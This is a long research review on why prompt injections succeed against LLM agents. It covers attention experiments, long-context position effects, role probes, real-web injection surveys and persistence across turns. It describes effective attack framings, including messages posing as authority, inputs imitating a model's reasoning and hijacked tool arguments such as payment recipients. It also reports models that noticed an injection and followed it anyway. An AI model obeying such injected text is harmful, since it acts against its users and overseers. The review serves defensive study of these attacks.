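Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, tested the causal role of attention in agent tasks. They used 90 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. The injection succeeded in 28 cases, partly succeeded in 30 and failed in 32. Successful injections received more attention from the last token than failed ones did, mainly in a handful of heads between layers 31 and 47. They then used attention knockout to stop the last token from attending to the injected text in one group of layers at a time, with different groups serving as controls. They counted a success as reversed if the model no longer made the tool call the attacker wanted.

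| Layers with blocked attention | Successes reversed |
|---|---|
| 3 to 27 | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| 31 to 47 | 9 of 28 (32%) |
| 51 to 63 | 3 of 28 (11%) |

The test blocked five layers in the middle group and seven in the early group, so the middle group's larger effect didn't come from blocking more layers. But the numbers are small. If the two groups were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 9 against 4 about one time in five.

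Chen and colleagues also varied the attention gradually by adding a constant to the injected text's logits in the same five middle layers. Subtracting 5, which divides each token's $e^s$ by 148, reversed 6 of the 28 successes. Subtracting 10 reversed 10 of them, one more than a complete block did, which gives some idea of the noise in these results.

Adding 10 to the logits in failed cases multiplied $e^s$ by about 22,000 and turned 15 of the 32 failures into successes. This is direct evidence for premise 3, because the injected text stayed the same and only the attention to it changed. The other 17 injections still failed, so their attention share can't have been the only reason they failed originally.

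The researchers conclude that an injection takes over once the attention it receives crosses a threshold. The number of failed injections that turned into successes rose with every increase in the attention boost, from 5 at the smallest to 15 at the largest. This rise would fit a threshold that differs from case to case or a gradual influence equally well.

### What the last token already contains

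The last token may already have received information from the injected instruction in an earlier layer than the one where the knockout blocks a path. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) instead changed the token's whole internal vector. They paired AgentDojo runs that had the same user task, one in which the agent was hijacked and one in which it resisted the attack. Copying the last token's vector at layer 20 from hijacked runs into resisted runs raised the attack success rate in the resisted runs to 65.4%. Copying in the other direction lowered the rate in the hijacked runs to 15.2%. Control changes to the resisted runs, such as inserting a random vector, gave success rates of 5.6% to 7.5%.

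These effects are much larger than those of the knockout, but the two measure different things. The copied vector contains everything the model has computed at that position, including its representation of the user's request and any tendency to refuse. Some of this information arrived through attention, but a small attention weight may have been enough to carry it, and how the model then processed it could matter more than the size of the weight.

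Yu and colleagues also found signs that a model can pick up an injected instruction again. They reduced the part of the last token's vector that distinguished hijacked runs from resisted ones. In runs with three or more steps, the attack success rate was 38.6% with this edit at layer 20 but 84.1% with it at layer 24. In single-step runs, the layer hardly mattered. Across runs of all lengths, the success rate was 32.3% when they edited the entire tool output at layer 24, compared with 54.2% when they edited only the last token.

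The last token may therefore have drawn on the unedited tool output again in later layers. Attention to the text that wraps the tool result also rose from 0.312 to 0.445 between layers 20 and 24, but Yu and colleagues did not establish that this caused the difference. If the explanation is right, correcting a model's state at one position won't protect a long session while the injected text remains in the context.

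### How much of the success attention explains

The knockout results suggest that direct attention from the last token, in the layers where it matters most, accounts for roughly a fifth to a third of successful injections. Chen and colleagues reversed 32% of the injections by blocking this attention in those layers, and 14% by blocking it in the early layers. Subtracting the 14% as a rough allowance for general disruption leaves 18%. With only 28 cases from one model, even the unadjusted 32% is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 51%.

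This estimate covers only a single path, not attention as a whole. The injected text could still reach the reply through layers the researchers left alone, or through other tokens that had already taken in its content. Ben-Tov and colleagues' knockout stopped nearly all of their jailbreaks, but those were mostly gibberish strings placed right before the role tags they had to influence. A readable instruction in a tool result probably has more ways to reach the reply, so blocking one would stop fewer attacks.

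## Position, length and instruction following in long contexts

A model can fail to follow an instruction from early in a long session because it doesn't find it, because it finds it but doesn't apply it, or because it follows a later instruction that contradicts it. The user sees a reply that breaks the early instruction in all three cases, but someone else has steered the session only in the third.

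### Primacy and recency

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues placed a key piece of information at different points in long inputs and checked whether models could retrieve it. Accuracy was high when the information came at the beginning or the end and dropped sharply when it came in the middle, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). This is called the "lost in the middle" effect. Researchers call the advantage of early text primacy and the advantage of late text recency.

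The same U-shape exists in models that haven't learned anything yet. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived it for untrained transformers, treating each token as attending evenly to itself and everything before it. The first token enters every one of these averages, and then the averages of averages in the next layer, so its influence grows with depth. The last token has a different advantage. Each layer adds the output of attention to a token's existing vector, so the last token always keeps a direct copy of itself. A toy example with four tokens shows both effects. The rows give the percentage of the last token's final vector that comes from each token:

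| Model | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of even attention | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Two layers | 52 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the existing vector | 26 | 19 | 16 | 39 |

For a network with $H$ layers, Chowdhury finds that the influence of text in the middle of the context is of order $1/(H-1)!$, which for 12 layers is about one in 40 million. Trained models do use this text, so training must overcome most of the bias.

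*Lost in the Middle* (2025), named after the effect, attributes more of the bias to training. Training on tasks that required retrieving information over long distances produced primacy, training on tasks that mostly needed recent information produced recency, and training on both produced the U-shape. The two accounts are compatible, since an architecture can supply a starting bias that training then strengthens or weakens. Together they could explain why the bias varies. According to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), some models favour the beginning and others the end, and the pattern changes with the task and context length.

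### Failing to find the text

Newer models show little of the dip in the middle, at least up to 64,000 tokens. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on an encyclopaedia of 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures. A simple program generated the text, so no model could know the answers from training. The questions were about facts 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through the text. With contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, all five models answered 98% to 100% correctly. If a third of the questions concerned the middle, accuracy there can't have been much below 94%.

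Problems appeared at 128,000 tokens and depended on formatting as well as length. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 38% of the questions correctly when the facts were in plain lines of text, but 82% to 87% when the same facts were in markdown, prose or tables. Token count alone can't explain the failure, because the plain version was the shortest, at about 94,000 tokens by a standard count, compared with 128,000 for the tables. At the longest setting, nominally 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash still scored 93% to 100%, depending on the format, and Sonnet 5 scored 67% to 87%.

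Many of these errors were refusals. In the longest markdown text, three quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers were that there wasn't enough information. When Eliav asked about facts that the text never gave, none of the models made one up in 5,760 attempts. That is reassuring for facts, because a question prompts the model to look for the answer and report that it is missing. A request later in a session doesn't prompt the model to check for an old rule, so a model that has lost track of the rule may carry on without it.

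Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, found a much earlier decline in an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They gave it 1,000 reading-comprehension questions, left each text at its natural length, and scored the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The score stayed near 0.56 until the text filled about 40% of the 128,000-token window, then fell to 0.30 at 50%.

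Using texts at their natural lengths avoids the damage that cutting or padding can do, but it means that the model never answers the same question at two lengths. Wang and colleagues took the short texts from one dataset and the long ones from another. The steep drop occurs within the range of lengths covered by the second dataset, so the change of dataset probably didn't cause it, but questions about a 64,000-token story may simply be harder than questions about a 50,000-token one. The score also doesn't show whether the model missed the relevant passage or found it and misunderstood it.

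### Knowing a rule and breaking it

Some popular tests of multi-turn conversation can't measure whether a model follows earlier instructions. Han (2025), in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo got the same average score on one of them, 7.94, whether it saw the whole conversation or only the latest request. Han therefore wrote about 1,100 conversations in which the last answer depends on earlier turns. In one task, the user asks the model to keep a credit card number secret and later requests an email that would naturally mention the number.

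GPT-4o could usually repeat earlier instructions. It repeated them word for word 61% of the time, and its average BLEU score, which measures overlap with the original wording and is 1 for an exact match, was 0.82. Yet its scores on five of the nine tasks fell as the conversations got longer, so Han concludes that forgetting can't be the main cause. However, the model repeated instructions in one set of conversations and had to follow them in another, so the results don't show that it could have repeated the rule in the cases where it broke it. Han also examined two failures of a Llama 3.2 model, which put most of its attention on the latest instruction. There were no successful cases for comparison, so this is only an illustration.

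Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, used two copies of the same conversation to test whether models remembered a rule and whether they followed it. The user first set a lasting rule, such as a price limit or a fixed list format, then asked ordinary questions, with no attacker and no reminder of the rule. The researchers then asked the next question in one copy and asked the model to list its active rules in the other. Across seven models, 79 of 875 answers broke the rule, and in 70 of those cases (89%) the model could still recite it. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures. The other six models could still recite the rule in 27 of their 32 failures.

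The 89% is probably higher than the rate at which models knowingly broke a rule, because an answer also counted as a failure if it kept the rule but didn't properly address the question. In a smaller check of 70 answers, where the two kinds of failure were scored separately, 30 answers failed but only 13 of those broke the rule.

A second experiment checked only compliance with the rule, in conversations of up to 50 turns with the six models other than Gemini. The models followed the rule in 94% of cases at turn 12 and 90% at turn 50. In all seven failures at turn 50, the model could still recite the rule, which is clearer evidence that a model can find an instruction and not apply it. But five of the seven involved counting something in the model's own answer, and such errors might well occur on the first turn too.

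Conversation length made little difference in Zhu and Yuan's main experiment, where the success rate was 91% at turn 3 and 90% at turn 12. The rate fell further in a pilot with 40 scenarios and longer conversations, from 96% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50 for GPT-5.4, and from 54% to 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Canaverde and colleagues saw widespread failures over 50 turns in one of their settings. Only two of their 11 models stayed above 70% accuracy throughout, and most of the others were below 60% by the end. Every constraint in force had appeared within the previous 15 turns, so distance from the instruction can't be the whole reason for the failures.

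The number of instructions may matter more than their distance. Eliav also asked the five models to write a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 simple rules, such as a required first word or a list of forbidden words. Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other models also fell to zero or nearly zero at 80 rules, regardless of how Eliav formatted the list.

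Part of this decline would occur even if each rule stayed equally easy to follow, because an essay fails if it breaks a single rule. If Sonnet 5 had kept each of 40 rules as reliably as it kept each of 10, and if the rules were independent, it would have written a perfect essay $0.938^4$, or 77%, of the time. The actual rate was 24%, so adding rules made each one harder to keep. Eliav varied context length only when testing recall, so the experiments don't show how well a model would follow even ten rules among 500,000 tokens of other text.

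### When instructions conflict

Position has its largest effects when two instructions contradict each other. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested this on 14 open models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. In a typical scenario, several sources each contain an instruction to use a different naming style for the fields in a file. A reply can follow only one of these instructions, and a program checks which. The researchers ran most models both with and without a reasoning step, for a total of 26 configurations and nearly 1.9 million scored replies.

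When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first. When the same instructions were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% followed the first, and replies followed the later one more often in 16 of the 26 configurations. The same model can therefore favour the first instruction or the last, depending on whether they are in the same message.

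How reliably a model follows a policy in the opening system message depends on the model family. When a later line conflicted with the policy, every Qwen model followed the later line in most cases. Qwen3-14B without reasoning followed the policy in 6% of cases. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, whose training ranked system and developer messages above the user's, mostly followed the policy when they acted. The conversations were short, so dilution is unlikely to explain why the Qwen models preferred the later line, and the gpt-oss results suggest that training can overcome this preference. Users would seldom learn that a conflict had occurred, because at most 2.9% of the replies mentioned it or hedged.

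Following the later instruction is often correct, since people change their minds. When the user revised or withdrew a rule in Zhu and Yuan's conversations, the models kept following the old one in only 1 of 35 trials. But when the researchers then inserted a reminder that the user hadn't written and that still listed the old rule, the models returned to it in 26 of 35 trials. An injected instruction that arrives after the user's request could exploit the same tendency to follow later text.

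Order also affects how models weigh conflicting evidence, again with no consistent advantage for earlier or later text. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that models were generally more accurate when the most recent source came later in the prompt, although order hardly affected some of them. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), by contrast, models were less likely to give up an answer if the evidence supporting it came first.

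### Injected instructions in long documents

Most earlier tests of prompt injection used inputs of a few hundred tokens at most. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, used documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. A model had to review a scientific paper, screen a résumé, review a code change or summarise an email thread. The injected text asked for an outcome that suited the attacker, such as a high score for the paper or approval of the code. In the test of position, it posed as a message from someone in authority, and the researchers placed it at different points in 100 documents per task. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

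| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Résumé screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The injected text worked about as well in the middle as at the end, and was weak only at the front. With 100 documents per task, each figure could be off by up to about 10 points, so the code review result is reliable, but the differences for email could be chance.

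Moving the injection also changed the text around it, so the effect of position is harder to isolate. The three positions were the introduction, methods section and conclusion in the papers, and the education section, work history and a footnote in the résumés. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier trusted instructions are less able to override an injection that comes late in the document, but they didn't measure attention or identify the mechanism.

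When Liu and colleagues repeated the task after the document, the attacks' average success rate fell only from 98% to 96%, which suggests that the last instruction doesn't always override earlier ones. The likely reason is that the injected request doesn't contradict the task. A model can review a paper exactly as the user asked and still give it the score the attacker wants, and repeating the task doesn't rule that out.

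The wording of the injection can matter much more than its position. When GPT-4.1 screened résumés, a bare instruction succeeded 18% of the time and a message posing as an authority succeeded 98% of the time. Newer models remain vulnerable to messages posing as an authority. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-5.6 gave the attacker's preferred answer 61% of the time with such a message and 8% of the time without any injection.

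### Injections on real web pages

Injections found on real web pages succeed far less often. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for typical phrases and added results from two services that scan the internet for servers. They confirmed about 15,400 injections on 11,700 pages, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections. They then picked 100 different injections and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them, each in four formats. They checked by hand whether the model followed the injection instead of summarising the page.

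| Models | Trials | Followed the injection | Ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% |
| Medium open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% |
| Large open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The errors occurred because some pages were too long for the model's context window. They lower the success rates slightly, but even excluding the runs with errors, the rate for small models would be only about 5%.

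The page's format also affected how often models followed the injections. They followed 3.9% when given plain text, 1.1% when given the page's HTML code and 0.2% when given the server's complete raw response. About 70% of all the injections the researchers found were in places that visitors never see, such as code comments and response headers. The HTML shows a model that such text is hidden, whereas in plain text it can look like any other sentence. Plain-text extraction also tends to discard comments and headers, so some of the 100 injections may never have reached the models in that format.

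These rates differ so much from the 53% to 100% in LongPIBench because the injections on the web are mostly crude. Nearly all of them openly tell the model to abandon its task, and many ask for something that would be absurd in a summary, such as random numbers or a story on an unrelated subject. Some come from site owners who want to disrupt or identify AI crawlers, not to deceive someone's assistant. The closed models pointed out the injection in a quarter of the trials. Models that recognised an injection usually resisted it, but in six cases a model warned about the injected instruction and followed it anyway.

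The gap nearly disappears for closed models when the task and the style of attack are similar. In LongPIBench's email summaries, a bare instruction succeeded 1% of the time on GPT-4o and never on GPT-4.1, close to the 0.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured. A message posing as an authority raised the two models' rates to 69% and 68%. The low success rate on the web is therefore better evidence that today's injections are unsophisticated than that the models are safe. Part of the gap remains for small models, since a bare instruction succeeded in 21% of Llama-3.1-8B's email summaries, while small models followed 8% of the web injections even in plain text.

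LongPIBench also counts as successes some outcomes that would have happened without an injection. GPT-4.1 approved 27% of the code changes when no injection was present, so the 30% success rate for a bare instruction in that task shows almost no effect.

### Whom length favours

Length gives the attacker a modest advantage. Liu and colleagues found that the injection succeeded in 92% of cases when the model saw only a paper's abstract, 93% when it saw two more sections, and at least 98% when it saw the full paper. The added text didn't weaken the attack, as it should have if dilution were the main influence, but the rates are too close to the maximum to show how much extra length helps.

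Longer inputs hurt defenders more than attackers. Several defences that stop injections in short inputs fail in long ones. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) compares matched short and long versions of 694 questions and reports a similar loss of accuracy or security in the long versions.

In a long session, a model also has to get many more replies right. A model that keeps a safety rule in 98% of its replies, independently each time, would get through 50 replies without a violation only 36% of the time, and an attacker may need just one violation. Similarly, an agent that read 100 pages with injections, each with the 0.6% success rate of the closed models, would follow at least one injection nearly half the time. Such pages are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on only about one in 124,000 of the web addresses in their main source, though their keyword search must have missed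 some. But an attacker who knows what an agent is likely to look up doesn't need to rely on the agent finding an injection by chance.

Coming last gives an instruction a smaller advantage than it first appears. The advantage is greatest when two instructions in separate messages conflict and the model hasn't been trained to rank their sources. In models like the Qwen family, an injection in a tool result gets this advantage over the system prompt, but against gpt-oss it was usually not enough. When the injected request is compatible with the user's task, as in the paper reviews, the order of the instructions hardly seems to matter.

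## Attention share or perceived authority

Injected messages written as if they came from someone in authority can succeed far more often than bare instructions. This could be because claims of authority attract more of the model's attention. Alternatively, the model may follow injected text when it represents that text as coming from someone entitled to give instructions, in which case any extra attention would result from the perceived authority.

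### Role tags and role probes

Role tags are meant to show a model how much authority each part of its input carries. A system prompt outranks a user's message, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions.

Ye and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's internal vectors reflect these tags. Ordinary conversations can't show this, because text in user tags also sounds like a user. They therefore took 250 passages of plain web text, put each one into all five kinds of tag (system, user, reasoning, reply and tool output), and trained a classifier to recognise the tag from a single token's vector $h$. The words were the same in all five versions, so the classifier could only learn what the tags do to the vectors. This classifier is a role probe, and its probability for the user role is the token's "userness":

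$$\text{userness}(h)=\frac{e^{w_{\text{user}}\cdot h+b_{\text{user}}}}{\sum_r e^{w_r\cdot h+b_r}}$$

The sum runs over the roles, and training sets a weight vector $w_r$ and a constant $b_r$ for each.

They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b. On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation inside user tags. In that last case, the reasoning's userness was only 2%.

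Text that people had written to chatbots showed the same pattern. Across 200 conversations and four models, its userness was 84% to almost 100% in user tags and 76% to 88% in tool tags. Ye and colleagues conclude that models infer roles from style more than from tags.

A model may still represent where a text came from when one probe gives a low reading, since the information could be elsewhere in the vectors. Yu and colleagues kept a command's wording the same and changed only whether the user wanted the model to carry it out or to summarise a note containing it. A classifier applied to the last token before the reply could distinguish the two cases with an AUROC of 0.924 in a Qwen model and 0.918 in a Llama model, even when the link between quotation marks and role was the reverse of the one in its training data. Models therefore represent whether a command is authorised, at least when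 the user's request makes this plain.

### Perceived role and attack success

Ye and colleagues tested whether userness was linked to attack success in 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file while it summarised a web page. Every attempt used the same command, but the text framing it varied. They measured userness on the command's tokens and grouped the attempts by it. The attack success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

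In a second test, the crafted input imitated the model's own reasoning. Over 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% to 90% as the probe classified the input more strongly as reasoning. Rewriting these inputs in ordinary prose while keeping the same argument cut their success rate from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

Both trends come from gpt-oss-20b alone. In the test with the agent, some framings might also have been more effective for reasons unrelated to userness. Ye and colleagues partly allowed for this by controlling for the role claimed in each framing. Their estimate implies that an increase of ten percentage points in userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8.

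However, a framing that raises userness may also raise attention, which they didn't measure. Gupta and Tembey found that an attention score and a role score both distinguished harmless inputs from successful attacks better than from failed attacks, as either explanation would predict.

### What perceived role cannot explain

Ye and colleagues also used their probes to study why long system prompts lose priority. In gpt-oss-20b, position mattered more than tags. Untagged text at the start of the input scored as almost entirely system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. In 160 prompts where the system and user instructions conflicted, the ratio of the two role scores was a better predictor of which instruction the model would follow than token count was (AUROC 0.74 versus 0.59).

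This could explain why the end of a long system prompt carries less weight than its beginning, but not why the same prompt loses influence over many turns. Masking prevents later text from changing the vectors of earlier tokens, so a role probe would give the system prompt the same score on turn 40 as on turn 2. The role encoded in the tokens of an injected instruction is also fixed once the model has read them, although the instruction's attention share can change as the session grows if it stays in the context.

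### Changing the perceived role directly

In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) tested perceived role by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal vectors or subtracting it from them. Steering along the axis between user text and tool text changed attack success in gpt-oss-20b. Steering at a comparable strength made no difference in Qwen3-30B, although Ye and colleagues had found that style outweighed tags in that model too. Steering along a different direction did change Qwen3-30B's behaviour, and that direction was learned by comparing injections the model followed with ones it resisted.

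Userness also predicted success only in gpt-oss-20b. Even there, in 96% of samples, the injected text looked more like tool output than the harmless record beside it did. Successful injections had higher userness than blocked ones, but they didn't need to look more like the user's words than the surrounding text.

The results from Yu and colleagues are similarly mixed. They learned a role direction by comparing commands to carry out with commands to summarise, then swapped the component along that direction between two runs of a Qwen model, one that called for a weather tool and one that called for a calculator. The swap changed the chosen tool in 82% to 98% of cases in layers 18 to 22, and never in layers 8 to 16. But both runs contained a genuine user request, so if the direction represented only role, there should have been little to swap. The direction probably also carries information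 about the coming action.

The role direction separated hijacked runs from resisted ones with an AUROC of up to 0.835, but editing it during attacks on a simulated Slack workspace left the attack success rate close to its usual 34.6%. A signal can therefore track the outcome of attacks without giving researchers a way to change it. Editing a direction learned from hijacked and resisted runs lowered the success rate to 21.2%.

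Claiming more authority doesn't always help an attacker either. Russinovich compared four levels of claimed authority. Attacks on gpt-oss-20b succeeded more often as the level rose, but attacks on Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air were most successful below the strongest level. On Gemma, the strongest claim reduced one kind of attack to 0 successes in 72 attempts. A very emphatic claim may be easier to recognise as an attack.

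### Recognising an injection and still acting on it

Recognising an injection doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether an agent had just read an injection. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on unfamiliar tasks, attacks and system prompts in eight models, from one with 2 billion parameters to Kimi K3. Two models carried the signal before any training as assistants.

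The signal was just as clear when attacks worked. Dong and colleagues collected 500 successful runs each from Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B, using injections that another model had rewritten until they succeeded. The probes identified the turns that followed an injection with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992.

They then examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had flagged it. GPT-5.4 judged Qwen3-8B's reasoning and next action. In 47.0% of the turns, the reasoning mentioned the risk but the action was not defensive. In 30.9%, the reasoning never mentioned the risk. In the remaining 22.1%, Qwen3-8B defended itself.

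The 47.0% comes from one small model in settings where attacks were especially effective. The attacker didn't necessarily win in all those turns, because the judge saw only the current turn. Of the turns in which the model defended itself, 92.9% came from runs where the attack eventually failed, but they made up only 47.8% of all turns from those runs. The two figures imply that about 29% of the turns without a defence also came from runs where the attack failed.

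Dong and colleagues compared the probe's scores with how much the model agreed with each of 128 statements. For Qwen3-8B, the scores best matched agreement with the statement that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond. That could also describe a harmless document, so a high score doesn't show that the model knew it was under attack. For the three models that resisted attacks best, the scores best matched agreement with a statement about outside instructions influencing the model's planned response. These three followed 1.6% of injections on average, compared with 13.6% for the other five. Resistance may depend on connecting the signal to the next action, though a comparison of eight models can't establish that.

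The gap also exists without prompt injection. *AURA-Eval* (2026) finds that agents act more safely when their reasoning evaluates a risk, but about half of Llama-3.1-8B's actions were unsafe even then. Overall, agents that acted unsafely had most often missed the risk and carried out the request. This doesn't contradict the 47.0%, because Dong and colleagues looked only at turns their probe had already flagged.

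*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and asked them, just before they confirmed a harmful action, whether to stop. They chose to stop in 29% to 45% of tasks when the relevant fact about a person was on the current page, but in only 2% to 14% when they had read it several screens earlier. A falling attention share could produce this pattern, but so could a failure to connect two facts.

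These results count against the simplest version of the role explanation, because a model that identifies a command as untrusted in its reasoning has not simply mistaken it for the user's. The injected tokens could still resemble user text internally, while later tokens represent the risk. The results don't count against the attention explanation, because a model may need to attend to an injection whether it warns about it or follows it.

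### A short, unremarkable instruction

If a model obeys a plain 15-token sentence on a web page despite giving it little attention, neither attention share nor perceived authority easily explains why. If the sentence's tokens had no logit lead over 10,000 other tokens, the sentence would receive 0.15% of the attention.

If overall attention share decides what a model does, the model shouldn't obey this sentence. In a more careful version of the attention explanation, the model obeys because a few important heads give the sentence a large share of their attention, which an average can hide. In a model with 1,024 heads, ten heads could each give the sentence 60% of their attention and the rest 0.15%, and the average would be only 0.7%. If this explanation is right, blocking those ten heads' attention to the sentence should stop the model from obeying it.

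The role explanation predicts high userness despite the low attention, because an ordinary request can sound as if it came from a user even if its text doesn't say that it did. But the sentence gives the model little text from which to infer a role. In the attacks that imitated reasoning, the probe's score started low and climbed over the passage.

Russinovich's results suggest that neither explanation covers every such case. Suppressing the internal signal for "treat this as an instruction" cut success by 65% to 79% for attacks that claimed authority, but by only 34% for bare instructions. This difference appeared in attacks that change a value an agent passes to a tool, such as the recipient of a payment, without changing which tool it chooses.

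In these attacks, classifiers that read the injected text's vectors could barely predict whether the model would adopt the value (AUROC 0.527). At the point where the model wrote the value, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.90. Between those points, the model had quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it. By then it could attend to its own copy, which was nearby and had genuine reasoning tags. Measuring attention to the web page, or the userness of the page's text, could miss the role of that copy.

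A model can also obey text that it correctly identifies as tool output. If a user asks an assistant to follow the instructions in a document, the user gives the document authority. Russinovich found that the "treat this as an instruction" signal was weak or absent in such cases.

### How both explanations could be true

Perceived role and attention can be two steps of one process. Suppose a token's vector is $x=c+u\,r$, where $c$ is its content, $r$ is a direction that represents "user text" and $u$ is how strongly the token points that way. Leaving aside the rescaling that models apply before attention, its logit and value become

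$$s=s_c+u\beta,\qquad v=cW_V+u\,rW_V$$

Here $s_c$ is the logit from content alone, $W_V$ is the matrix that produces values, and $\beta$ measures how well the role direction matches the current query. If $\beta$ is 2, raising $u$ from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the logit. For a 20-token instruction whose logits start 3 above those of 10,000 other tokens, this would raise the attention share from 3.9% to 22.9%.

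The role also changes the instruction's value vector, and so how much the instruction contributes at a given attention weight. If an instruction looked enough like the user's, even a small weight could be enough to convey its authority. The instruction would still affect the reply through attention, but the size of its attention share wouldn't determine whether the model obeyed.

### Separating attention from perceived role

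Steering doesn't separate the two, because it changes the keys as well as the values of the injected tokens, so attention can change along with the perceived role. A cleaner experiment would hold one fixed while changing the other. The possible results are:

| Change | Attention alone decides | Role works by attracting attention | Role works through the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attention, same role | More attacks succeed | More attacks succeed | Little change |
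| More user-like, attention weights frozen | Little change | Little change | More attacks succeed |
| More user-like, attention free to change | Little change | More attacks succeed | More attacks succeed |

Researchers can easily change attention share alone by raising the injected text's attention logits only for tokens that come after it. Causal masking prevents the injected tokens from attending to those later tokens, so their own vectors, and any role-probe score based on them, stay the same. To change perceived authority alone, researchers would record the attention weights from a normal run, then edit the role component of the injected tokens while forcing the model to use the recorded weights.

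The attention boost by Chen and colleagues comes close to the first test. About half of the injections that had failed succeeded once they received more attention, which is hard to explain if attention plays no part. An easy next step would be to measure the userness of the injections that then succeeded and of those that still failed. If those that still failed had much lower userness, that would suggest that an injected instruction needs both attention and perceived authority to succeed.

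## Whether the influence lasts through a session

Most of the experiments so far stop after one reply or one short task. To capture a session, an injected instruction must also keep influencing the model in later turns. This could happen in at least five ways, which differ greatly in what they require of the model's attention.

| Route | What holds the influence in the meantime | Must the model attend to the input again? |
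|---|---|---|
| Rereading | The input's own tokens | Yes, on every turn it affects |
| Repetition | The model's own replies | No |
| Waiting for a condition | The input's own tokens | Yes, but only when the condition is met |
| Cached trace | Stored keys and values of later tokens | No |
| Summary or memory | Text the model wrote, which the software loads again | No |

Deleting the input from the context blocks two routes, rereading and waiting, but not the other three. Several routes can operate at once, and most experiments measure whether an influence lasted without isolating which routes it lasted through.

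### Ten turns later

In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) injected one of four kinds of content into a conversation with Llama-3.1-8B, continued with unrelated questions, and tested at intervals whether the replies still reflected the injected content. Another model judged the replies. Wang ran ten conversations for each kind of content.

| Injected content | Turn 0 | Turn 10 | 95% interval at turn 10 |
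|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 100% | 100% | 72–100% |
| Instruction | 100% | 100% | 72–100% |
| Persona | 90% | 10% | 2–40% |
| False fact | 0% | 0% | 0–28% |

The persona's drop from nine conversations to one is too large to attribute to chance, and it fits the persona drift that Leins and colleagues measured. The two 100% rates are uncertain because ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 72%.

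Wang suggests that a model can reject a false fact because it has the correct information, but has nothing to check a preference against. But the pattern changed when Wang extended the test to 20 turns on three other models, with five conversations per combination. The table gives the number of conversations with the injected behaviour at turns 0 and 20.

| Model | Preference | Instruction | Persona | False fact |
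|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-coder-3B | 5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 0 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5-coder-7B | 5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 0 → 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 → 5 | 0 → 5 | 3 → 5 | 0 → 0 |

Only the preference lasted on every model. Both Qwen models came to accept the false fact, and GPT-4o-mini never did.

In three of the twelve combinations, the behaviour was absent at turn 0 and present in all five conversations at turn 20. (Wang counts four, but GPT-4o-mini already showed the persona in three conversations at turn 0.) A check run only right after the injection would have missed the behaviour in these three combinations. If later turns only diluted the injected content, the behaviour should have become less common. Wang suggests that it became more common because chat training rewards consistency with the context, which would reinforce the injected content over time, but the experiment didn't test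 this.

These studies tested small or older models in short conversations. Wang capped replies at 512 tokens, so 20 replies total about 10,000 tokens at most, far less than a long agent session. One of Wang's injection methods also placed the content in the system prompt, where instructions carry more authority than on a web page. Because the injected text stayed in the conversation, the results don't show whether its influence lasted because the model reread it or because the model repeated its own earlier replies.

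### Influence through the model's own text

Another of Wang's experiments comes closer to isolating repetition. Four agents, each running GPT-4o-mini with its own context, worked on a task in sequence, and only the first received the injected content. In 100 runs, that content appeared in the first agent's output 40 times, the second's 47 times, the third's 72 times and the fourth's 75 times.

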